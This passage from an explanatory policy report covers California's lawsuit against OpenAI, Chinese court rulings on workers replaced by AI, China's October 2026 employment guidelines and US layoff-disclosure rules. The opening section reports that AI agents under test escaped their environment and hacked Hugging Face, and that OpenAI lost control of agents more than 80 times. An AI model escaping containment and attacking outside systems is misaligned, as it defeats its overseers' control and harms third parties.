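In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

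The first of the suit's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but in fact broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

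The second claim is public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it.

The first claim depends largely on whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This gap helps the state's case. OpenAI could reply that it disclosed the serious incidents and left out trivial ones. A court would need details of the undisclosed incidents to judge that defense.

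The nuisance claim may be harder to prove because the state must show a danger to the community, and the known victims are a limited number of organisations. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models or applications. The state cites further attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information, and argues that the known cases may be only a small part of the problem.

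California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the violations. The order could matter most because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, which may be a reason to regulate the whole industry but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

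The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The case is at its first stage, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

### SB 53 and the other lawsuits

California's disclosure law for frontier developers, SB 53, had been in force for more than ten months when Bonta sued. But the heading of the complaint cites two much older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet.

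The older laws have some advantages over SB 53 for the state. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, and the reports of the Hugging Face attack describe nothing on that scale. The Unfair Competition Law applies to misleading business practices of any size. Its penalties can also total more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation if a court counts many small violations.

Four days before Bonta sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a much broader suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Like Bonta, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.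 They have a harder task than the attorney general because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. Private plaintiffs also cannot collect civil penalties under that law.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm they say ChatGPT caused its users. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The California complaint names no executive. Chinese regulators often penalise individual employees, as they did at ByteDance, but the public usually doesn't learn the employees' names or what happened to them.

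### Speed, openness and the size of the sanctions

Chinese regulators can act faster because they investigate, decide and impose the penalty themselves. California sued about four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a judgment could take years. Until then, OpenAI can continue the disputed practices unless a judge orders it to stop. The CAC has not said when it inspected the ByteDance products, so the full length of that case is unknown.

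The American case is far more open than the Chinese ones. California published a detailed complaint, and OpenAI can answer each allegation. The complaint gives only the state's side, but outsiders can compare it with the company's reports and with any evidence that later comes out in court. Other companies could learn from the CAC's short announcement that labelling mattered, but they could learn little about how much labelling was enough.

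OpenAI can also contest its case more fully, by asking the judge to dismiss the suit, demanding evidence from the state and appealing if it loses. These rights protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated regulator, but they also favour companies that can afford years of litigation.

Both companies take in well over $10 billion a year. The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law would be less than 0.015% of that. The possible penalty in California depends on what the court counts as a violation:

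- If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, and held both defendants liable for all of them, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.
- If it counted one violation for each of a million users who had relied on a misleading statement, the same calculation would give $5 billion.

The first sum would be trivial for OpenAI and the second could threaten its finances. This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle. Any civil penalties would go to public authorities, although California's request for restitution could return money to people who lost it. The announced measures against ByteDance do not compensate users.

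### What the published cases leave out

Much Chinese enforcement ends without a formal penalty. In Changsha, the capital of Hunan Province, regulators held 259 enforcement interviews in 2025 but penalised only 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. A company may change a product after an interview, or avoid launching a feature because it expects to be called in. Counts of fines therefore understate the regulator's influence. It is also hard to tell from them whether the regulator's demands were reasonable, because a court has no decision to review when a company complies quietly.

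People who lose their accounts are even harder to trace. The CAC said in its notice on the second phase of its campaign that accounts were dealt with under both the law and the platforms' user agreements. A person banned under a user agreement may have only the complaints process of the platform, which is under pressure to remove more content.

In the United States, negotiations can replace a public ruling. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI without going to court, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Companies also often settle lawsuits without admitting wrongdoing. Settlements can bring quicker changes but leave other developers unsure what the law requires.

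OpenAI had already reached one such agreement with California. Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating over the company's restructuring plans. In October 2025 the office announced concessions, including commitments that OpenAI would prioritise safety and stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Just over a year later, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

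## Chinese workers replaced by AI: the Hangzhou ruling and the October 2026 guidelines

On 28 April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, a centre of the AI industry in eastern China, published its ruling against a technology company that had dismissed an employee after AI took over his work. In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for officials on limiting the harm AI does to employment. Workers can enforce the law the court applied, but the guidelines are only opinions and give dismissed workers no new right to sue.

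### The Zhou case

The court identified the worker only by his surname, Zhou. He joined the company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*. He checked the output of large language models, which included matching users' queries with the models and filtering out content that was illegal or violated privacy. Later, models could do this checking themselves.

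In early 2025 the company offered Zhou a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month, a pay cut of 40%. He refused. The company then ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

Reports differ on the reason the company gave. EHangzhou mentions restructuring and reduced staffing needs, while CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, mentions "AI-driven project optimization". According to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*, Zhou learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI had made his work redundant. Other employers might avoid mentioning AI, although a Chinese employer generally has to prove its grounds for dismissal.

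The dispute went through three stages:

1. Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more money. The panel ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and supported his claim.
2. In August 2025 the company sued in a district court in Hangzhou, which also sided with Zhou.
3. The company appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost again.

The intermediate court published the case just before International Workers' Day, in a set of examples about the rights of AI companies and their workers.

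### Why adopting AI was not a "major change"

A Chinese employer needs a legal ground to dismiss someone, whereas most American employers do not. The Zhou case turned on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which allows a dismissal if three conditions hold:

- There has been a major change in the objective circumstances on which the contract was based.
- The change makes it impossible to perform the contract.
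- The employer and the worker have discussed new terms and failed to agree.

The employer must also pay severance and give either 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay, according to CBL Translations, a legal translation company.

The Hangzhou court found that Zhou's employer had not met these conditions. A major change typically means an event such as a relocation or merger, and the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform. The court also found the new job offer unreasonable because of the large pay cut. Judge Shi Guoqiang explained that the company dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper, which is not an objective change in circumstances.

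An earlier Beijing case had a similar result. Liu began collecting map data by hand for a technology company on 1 July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to AI-automated collection and abolished his department. It dismissed him under Article 40(3) at the end of that year. An arbitration panel and then two courts ruled for Liu, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Beijing's labour bureau published the dispute as one of its ten typical arbitration cases of 2025.

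The Beijing panel relied on a definition that the city's high court and arbitration commission had issued in April 2024. It defines a major change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, and that prevents them from carrying out the main terms or makes doing so excessively costly or unfair. Typical examples, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move, stop production or make something else.

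The panel decided that adopting AI was different because the company had chosen it to compete. Technological change is a normal business risk, and the company was trying to pass it on to Liu. The company had also failed to prove that it discussed new contract terms with him before dismissing him.

One objection to the Beijing panel's reasoning is that Liu's employer could hardly have predicted in 2009 that AI would one day collect map data. The panel's argument holds only if employers should expect technological change in general, even when they cannot foresee the particular technology. Companies also choose to merge, and often to relocate, so whether a change was voluntary cannot settle every case. According to CBL Translations, the former labour ministry's examples of changed circumstances include restructuring and new business models, and courts have wide discretion.

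The Hangzhou court's reasoning is narrower and easier to defend. The company still needed someone to do the work, or at least had not shown otherwise, and it offered Zhou a much worse job. An employer that offered retraining and a job with pay similar to the old one would have a better case.

Neither ruling directly covers a company that loses its customers to AI. A translation agency that has never adopted AI might have to cut staff because its clients now use chatbots. It could argue that it was in real financial difficulty and had not chosen the change. The Hangzhou court noted that Zhou's dismissal was not due to downsizing or operating difficulties (Pak, 2026, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*).

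### How much the workers received

For a lawful dismissal under Article 40, a worker receives one month's pay for each year of service. A final partial year counts as a full year if it is six months or longer, and as half a year if it is shorter. Monthly pay means the average over the previous 12 months. If that average is more than three times the local average wage, the law caps monthly pay at three times the local average and the number of years at 12. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double the total.

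Liu's case illustrates the formula. *China on AI Job Loss*, an essay by Stephen G. for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the award as 791,815 yuan.

- From July 2009 to late 2024 is 15 full years and part of another. The remainder was less than six months, so severance would be 15.5 months' pay.
- Doubling this gives 31 months' pay.
- Dividing 791,815 by 31 gives about 25,540 yuan a month.

That would be a plausible salary for an experienced technology worker in Beijing, so the award fits the formula if the cap did not apply and the sum included nothing else.

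Zhou's case is harder to reconcile. He had worked for a little over two years, and the company sued after arbitration in August 2025, so it must have dismissed him before then. At 25,000 yuan a month, the formula allows two possibilities:

| Service when dismissed | Months of severance | Lawful dismissal | Unlawful dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than two and a half years | 2.5 | 62,500 yuan | 125,000 yuan |
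| Two and a half years or more | 3 | 75,000 yuan | 150,000 yuan |

Sixth Tone reports an award of more than 260,000 yuan, at least 110,000 yuan above the higher result. It describes the money as compensation for unlawful dismissal "and related losses" but gives no breakdown. Those losses might include unpaid bonuses or unused leave. Zhou's average pay might also have been higher than his basic salary, but it would explain the whole award only if it exceeded 43,000 yuan a month. The cap cannot explain the difference because it only reduces payments.

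The company had earlier offered Zhou 311,695 yuan, which was more than the reported award. ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news service, says that he won "extra compensation". If that means he received both sums, the total would be about 572,000 yuan, or nearly 23 months' salary. If the award replaced the offer, he received less than he had turned down, which is hard to reconcile with reports that the panel supported his demand for more. The formula therefore explains the minimum Zhou could expect but not the amount he reportedly won.

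A third published case ended in a smaller award. A Guangzhou technology company dismissed a graphic designer named Wei after AI took over his work, and paid him 41,000 yuan in severance. The courts ordered it to pay another 35,000 yuan, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Judge Chen Shiyuan wrote that employers should offer affected employees other positions or training before ending their contracts.

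These sums are small compared with what an employer can save. Under the formula, dismissing Zhou unlawfully would cost at most 75,000 yuan (three months of his salary) more than dismissing him lawfully. Even the reported award of 260,000 yuan was less than 11 months' salary. If the AI system cost little to run, the company would recover that amount within a year and keep the savings after that. Workers with short service, who are common in a young industry, receive the least under the formula.

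An unlawfully dismissed worker in China can ask for the job back instead of compensation if the contract can still be continued. In all three cases, the reported remedy was money.

### How employers can still replace workers lawfully

Chinese law does not ban replacing workers with AI, although some headlines made the rulings sound as if it did. Taylor Wessing points to termination by agreement and mass redundancy as lawful alternatives.

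| Route | Main conditions | Payment to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual agreement (Article 36) | The worker consents | Severance if the employer proposed it, often with a negotiated extra |
| Changed circumstances (Article 40) | A genuine major change, failed talks, and notice or a month's pay | Severance |
| Mass redundancy (Article 41) | At least 20 workers or 10% of staff, consultation 30 days ahead, and a report to the labour authorities | Severance |
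| End of a fixed-term contract | The employer waits until the contract expires, although long-serving workers can often demand a permanent one | Usually severance |

The mass redundancy rules list "major technological innovation" as a ground for cutting jobs, if the company still needs to cut them after trying to change workers' contracts. The Beijing and Hangzhou rulings stop a company that replaces one person with AI from treating the technology as a major change, but a company that replaces 50 people may be able to cite technological innovation. Liu's employer abolished a whole department and might have been able to use the mass redundancy rules if enough people worked there.

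The procedure does give workers some time and information. The employer must explain its plan to the union or the whole staff and listen to their views. It must then report the plan to the labour authorities, but it does not legally need their approval.

Companies also have less visible ways to reduce staff. Stephen G. mentions not replacing people who leave, using short contracts, and labour dispatch, in which an agency employs the workers and sends them to another company. A business that expects AI to do a job within two years has good reason to offer a contract no longer than that.

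### Why few workers may benefit from the rulings

Courts elsewhere in China do not have to follow the Hangzhou decision because the country has no general system of binding precedent. The Supreme People's Court does, however, publish guiding cases that lower courts should consult. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later rulings. That label gives the judgment some influence, and an employer that ignored three published decisions from different cities would be taking a risk.

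Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, expects courts to look at whether circumstances really changed, whether the employer negotiated fairly, and whether it offered training and another job. Jiang also said people were now far more willing to use the law, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

A worker must still go to arbitration before suing, according to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026). Arbitration is free, but the employer can then take the dispute to court, as Zhou's did. More than a year passed between the company's offer to Zhou and the publication of the final ruling, so someone who needs a new job quickly may prefer a smaller settlement.

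Many workers also fear that an arbitration record will put off future employers. Stephen G. found this concern on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, where users argued that companies risk little by refusing severance because most people will not pursue it. These anonymous comments do not show how often this happens. Some workers do pursue claims. Hangzhou handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, almost 62% more than the year before, though only some involved AI.

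The published cases cannot show how a typical worker fares, because officials and courts selected them. Eli Friedman, a professor of labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, considers the laws more protective than Germany's in some respects. These views can both be correct, because strong legal protections do little for workers who rarely use them.

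Workers cannot form an independent union to make the process easier. The only legal union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, operates under the Communist Party's leadership. It can support individual workers and propose policies, but it does not organise strikes to win a larger share of the savings from automation for them.

The federation has nevertheless taken up the issue. At China's annual legislative meetings in 2025, Lü Guoquan, the federation's chief of staff, pointed to foreign practices that China could copy. One would bar companies from replacing more than 30% of the workers in a single position, another would require them to spend part of their savings from automation on training, and a third would add taxes of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. In early 2026, union delegates at Shanghai's political meetings also discussed jobs lost to AI, according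 to Workers' Daily, the federation's newspaper.

### How the October guidelines came about

The Party and the State Council had recognised the problem before the Zhou case. In guidelines issued in September 2024, they called for a response to AI's effect on employment (Zhou Jin, 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*). The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 repeated the concern.

In November 2025 the Central Party School's newspaper, Study Times, published an article by Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the planning agency (NDRC). Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* includes a translation. Gong wrote that AI was already replacing some workers, that this was spreading from low-skilled to more skilled jobs, and that China's laws and its systems for monitoring job losses had not kept up. Gong recommended better training, early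 warnings of job losses and wider social security for flexible workers. The October guidelines include all three in some form.

The labour ministry announced on 27 January 2026 that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs, according to *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li, 2026). The State Council's employment plan, published in June, treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement, which helps explain why the government worries about AI while promoting it. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 who were looking for work in June could not find any.

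The General Office of the State Council addressed its guidelines to every province and ministry. It dated them 16 October 2026 and published them a week later as document No. 29 of the year. In the title, the office calls for "employment-friendly" development that adapts to AI.

### The six areas and 18 tasks

The guidelines combine measures to create jobs, train people and protect those who lose work. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises their six areas in English, and the Chinese text gives the details.

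| Area | Tasks | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs with AI | 4 | New AI industries, support for small companies and start-ups, new occupations |
| Employment-friendly adoption | 3 | People and machines working together, slower displacement, assessment of risks to jobs |
| Skills | 2 | University courses, vocational training, public education about AI |
| Employment services | 3 | AI tools for matching people with jobs and benefits, help for displaced workers |
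| Rights and social security | 3 | Labour rights, cover for flexible workers, income distribution |
| Monitoring and response | 3 | Shared data, surveys, research centres, plans for large job losses |

Nine of the tasks concern job creation, skills or employment services. This fits the government's view that the main problem is a mismatch between workers and jobs. The guidelines encourage graduates, migrant workers and unemployed people to take AI training, and tell local governments to base courses on what employers need.

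Subsidies and training do not always lead to lasting employment. Stephen G. cites 2023 research that found that Chinese government subsidies were associated with higher employment when companies received them, but that the gains reversed a year later. The guidelines include no check on whether new jobs last.

Under the guidelines, officials should first introduce AI in dangerous work and jobs with labour shortages, an idea carried over from AI Plus. In labour-intensive industries, they should manage the scope, intensity and pace of adoption to limit the effect on workers as far as possible. The guidelines do not name these industries or limit how many jobs a company may replace. A local government could still slow adoption, for example by delaying a subsidy for new machines at a clothing factory.

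That official would also have reasons to speed up adoption. The first of the guidelines' 18 tasks is to carry out AI Plus, which has adoption targets, but the guidelines set no matching target for jobs saved or workers rehired. The NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus, must also help carry out the guidelines. Sheehan, quoted by The Star, sees a tension between an all-out push to spread AI and the hope that this will not affect any jobs.

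### What is required and what is only encouraged

The Chinese text of the guidelines encourages but does not require companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period" and, when they introduce AI on a large scale, to tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) preserves this distinction in English. The General Office does not say how long the buffer should last or set a penalty for companies that ignore it.

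Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the national legislature, had suggested a grace period of six to 12 months before layoffs. The guidelines take up the general idea but not the specific length. They apply it to large-scale adoption of AI, so an employer replacing one person, as in the Zhou case, might not think it applies.

The instruction on risk assessment is firmer, but it applies mainly to officials. When they review an AI project in a field that companies need permission to enter, they must also assess the threat to employment if the project could cause large job losses. Robotaxi services, which need permission to operate on public roads, are a likely example. Government departments must then coordinate help for workers who have to change jobs. The text does not require reviewers to reject a high-risk project, and assessment in other fields depends on local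 circumstances.

| Subject | Who should act | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice and a buffer period | Companies | Encouragement |
| Risk assessment for projects that need market entry approval | Government reviewers | Instruction, with no stated threshold for refusal |
| Slower adoption in labour-intensive industries | Officials | Instruction, with no numerical limit |
| Advice, training and job offers for displaced workers | Labour departments | Instruction, for people who qualify |
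| Unemployment benefits, in full and on time | Insurance authorities | Instruction, for people with insurance |
| Pay, rest, leave and workplace safety | Companies, under official supervision | Existing legal duties |

The guidelines therefore add no legal duty for a private employer that wants to replace a worker with AI. They do direct officials to act against unlawful uses of algorithms, such as discriminatory hiring, fake job advertisements, and violations of privacy or the right to rest. This could help workers if labour departments carry it out, because officials can investigate without waiting for someone to sue.

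Task 11 includes using AI in labour mediation and arbitration. That might shorten cases like Zhou's, but it would not remove the fear of having an arbitration record.

Local governments may still act on the guidelines, as Chongqing did on AI Plus. Hunan had already included employment risk assessments in its AI Plus plan in October 2025. Like the five-year plan, the guidelines call for a survey of AI's effect on jobs. If the government publishes the results, outsiders could better judge whether the policy works.

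### What "income distribution" means in the guidelines

According to Xinhua's summary, the guidelines call for "refining income distribution mechanisms to adapt to advances in AI". The full text of task 15 is much narrower than this wording, which could suggest that workers in general will get a larger share of the profits.

Companies are to create pay systems suited to people who work in AI, and to reward highly qualified staff for the value of their knowledge. The government also wants companies to follow its reference guidelines on minimum pay for skilled workers. These measures could raise pay for engineers and technicians, but they offer little to customer service workers who lose their jobs.

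The rest of the task is broader and less specific. It encourages companies to put more into open-source and public-interest AI, and promotes new forms of work that use AI agents, so that workers can extend their abilities, take part in technological progress and benefit from it. For example, someone who can use a free model to start a small business might gain. Task 14 adds that the country should use AI's "dividends" to protect jobs and improve people's lives, but it does not include a tax, a fund or a share of company profits to pay for this.

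The government had stronger proposals to choose from. Lü's proposed taxes and compulsory spending on training would have moved money from companies that automate to workers. Geopolitechs lists other ideas from the Chinese debate, including shorter working hours and funds to help people change jobs. The October guidelines include none of these measures, although the General Office calls for more research on how AI affects income distribution.

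Some people within the Party system see the problem more broadly. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, spoke at a recent forum about the "Engels' pause", a period during the Industrial Revolution when output grew but workers' wages lagged behind. Wang attributed the lag to how society organised production rather than to the technology, and argued that China should therefore share the gains. The guidelines include this aim but few ways to achieve it.

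### Who can collect unemployment insurance

The guidelines promise displaced workers their unemployment benefits in full and on time, but only if they are insured and meet the existing conditions. Generally, the worker and the employer must have contributed for at least a year, the worker must have lost the job involuntarily, and the worker must register as unemployed and look for work.

Roughly 245 million people had unemployment insurance at the end of 2024, about half of China's urban workforce. Some of the others, including many public officials, have secure jobs and may not need it. But many migrant workers and people at small companies also lack it, and the guidelines do not extend it to them.

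Even insured workers receive little compared with a technology salary. Local governments set the unemployment benefit below the local minimum wage, which was 2,490 yuan a month in Hangzhou in early 2025. Zhou would have received less than a tenth of his former pay, for up to a year. Liu, who had worked for more than 15 years, could have qualified for up to two years. Severance was worth far more than insurance to both men, so the rulings matter most to workers who had well-paid jobs and formal contracts.

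The guidelines do not adopt Liu Qingfeng's proposal for special insurance against job losses caused by AI, which would have gone further, and they announce no new budget for displaced workers. By contrast, the government committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, according to Stephen G. That is about 77,000 yuan per person. Local governments were expected to contribute similar sums, but many now have heavy debts, which would make such a programme harder to repeat.

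### Gig workers and people looking for their first job

More than 200 million people in China work in the gig economy, according to The Star. Many deliver meals or drive for ride-hailing apps, and robotaxis and delivery drones could eventually replace some of them.

The Zhou ruling would usually not help a driver in that position. Severance depends on an employment relationship, and platforms generally do not treat drivers and couriers as employees. A driver can ask an arbitration panel or court to recognise one, but would have to win that argument before claiming unlawful dismissal. A platform can also send a driver fewer orders as robotaxis take over, without formally ending the work.

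Unemployment insurance has a similar gap because it relies on contributions from an employer. The October guidelines encourage flexible workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees and expand trials of work-injury insurance. These measures would help a courier who grows old or has an accident, but they would not replace the income of a courier who loses work to a drone. The guidelines do not mention unemployment insurance in their section on gig workers.

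The economist Cai Fang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* that wider reforms to social welfare and household registration are necessary to deal with the disruption AI will cause. Household registration ties many public services to a person's official home, so the reforms would matter especially to migrants, who may live for years in a city without full access to its services.

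Young people looking for their first job also fall outside most of these protections. If a company uses AI instead of hiring a graduate, it dismisses nobody and owes no severance. The graduate has usually not paid into unemployment insurance, so cannot collect it. Graduates can join the training programmes in the guidelines, but their chances of finding work afterwards depend on how many employers are still hiring. Strong dismissal rules could also make employers more cautious about hiring permanent staff for work that AI may soon be able to do.

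## American layoff notices and the bills in Congress

Most American companies could have dismissed a worker like Zhou, the Hangzhou quality supervisor whose job AI took over, without giving a reason or paying severance. Federal law requires advance notice of some large layoffs, and several states now want employers to disclose whether AI contributed to the layoffs. Members of Congress have proposed bills for better data, longer unemployment benefits and taxes on AI companies, but none had become law by early December 2026.

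### At-will employment and the WARN Act

In every state except Montana, employment is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason that is not specifically unlawful. An employer may not dismiss someone because of race or for complaining about unpaid wages, for example, but it may replace a worker with cheaper software. Union contracts often give more protection, but only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

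The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 regulates the timing of large layoffs. It applies to employers with 100 or more employees and requires 60 days' notice, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), from an association of human resources professionals. Leaving out part-time and recently hired staff, an employer must give notice if it:

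- closes a site or unit and at least 50 people there lose their jobs;
- lays off at least 50 people who make up a third or more of the workforce at one site;
- lays off at least 500 people at one site, whatever their share of the workforce.

An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits. The Labor Department does not enforce the Act, so the workers have to sue. An employer that gives proper notice owes its workers only their normal wages until they leave.

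Some states have stricter versions. New York's covers employers with 50 or more employees and generally requires 90 days' notice. It applies to layoffs of at least 25 full-time workers if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, and to layoffs of 250 or more regardless of their share (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). California's covers any layoff of 50 or more workers at a site with at least 75.

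These thresholds leave large gaps. A company that replaced 60 of the 300 people at its only office with AI would have to give notice in California, but not in New York under either state or federal law, because 60 is only a fifth of the workforce.

### What a worker in Zhou's position would receive

Zhou earned about $3,640 a month, or $840 a week. Many states set unemployment benefits at roughly half of previous pay, up to a maximum. An American on the same salary might receive:

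- **If dismissed alone:** no severance by law, and unemployment benefits of about $420 a week, or $10,920 over 26 weeks.
- **If laid off in a large group with 60 days' notice:** about $7,300 in wages during the notice period, then the same benefits.
- **If laid off in a large group without notice:** up to about $7,300 in back pay, probably after a lawsuit, and the same benefits.

Zhou was dismissed alone, so the first case is closest to his. He reportedly won about $38,000. Many American employers pay severance voluntarily, often in return for a promise not to sue, but workers have no right to it without a contract or company policy.

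Benefits also depend heavily on the state. Florida has long paid at most $275 a week, usually for 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so this worker would receive $3,300 there.

American and Chinese protections are closer for group layoffs. The American notice period is 60 days, twice the 30 days of consultation that Chinese law requires, but Chinese workers also receive severance.

### Zero in New York, 142,393 nationwide

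In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labour department to collect more information about layoffs. Since March 2025, the state's WARN form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, according to the National Law Review. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology.

Over roughly the first year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting nearly 28,300 workers. None gave AI as the reason, as Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports.

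Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work, keeps a very different count, tracking the job cuts that employers across the country announce and the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the firm attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

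AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because the total fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts linked to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026). But the number of cuts attributed to AI also rose, by 160%.

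### Why the two counts differ

The counts cover different places and mostly different periods, since New York's year ended in early 2026, before most of the cuts in Challenger's 2026 figure. A fairer comparison uses Challenger's figures for January to November 2025, when employers attributed 4.7% of announced cuts to AI. If that share had applied to the 28,300 workers in New York, employers would have attributed about 1,300 of their job losses to AI. A few large companies in other states could account for many of Challenger's cases, so New York's count of zero is possible, but it is still surprisingly low.

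Challenger also counts planned job cuts, while a WARN notice covers specific jobs that will soon end. In November Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Challenger can count such cuts years before some of the workers leave, and some may keep their jobs if the company changes its plans.

One or two such plans can change the monthly figures sharply. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

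Both methods miss most layoffs. American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, many of them at small companies or in groups too small to require notice or attract attention. Challenger's AI figure for 11 months is less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges over the same period.

Companies' incentives also raise one count and lower the other. Investors may welcome a plan to do more work with fewer people, so a company has a reason to mention AI when it announces cuts. It has no such reason to tick the box on a state form, and doing so could bring bad publicity. When New York announced the policy, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned that employers might be reluctant to admit they had cut jobs because of AI.

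In early 2024, Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers, according to Fortune (2024).

The terms are also vague. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Suppose a company loses customers, buys an AI system and lays off 40 support staff. It could blame weak sales, AI or both. Another company might cut staff to pay for data centres and call the cuts AI-related, although no AI system took over their work.

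A New York Fed survey suggests that New York's zero is not entirely due to employers' reluctance to report AI layoffs. Very few of the businesses surveyed in New York and northern New Jersey reported laying off workers because of AI, and they had less reason to hide layoffs because survey answers don't put a company's name on a public notice. However, some had reduced hiring because of AI, and firms expected more layoffs in future, especially of workers with college degrees. Reduced hiring doesn't trigger a WARN notice, so New York's form could miss a large effect on jobs even if every employer answered honestly.

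AI has therefore probably caused some layoffs in New York, but the national total could be well below Challenger's figure. Studies of payroll data can test this better because they do not depend on employers' explanations for layoffs.

### What California, Connecticut and New York have added

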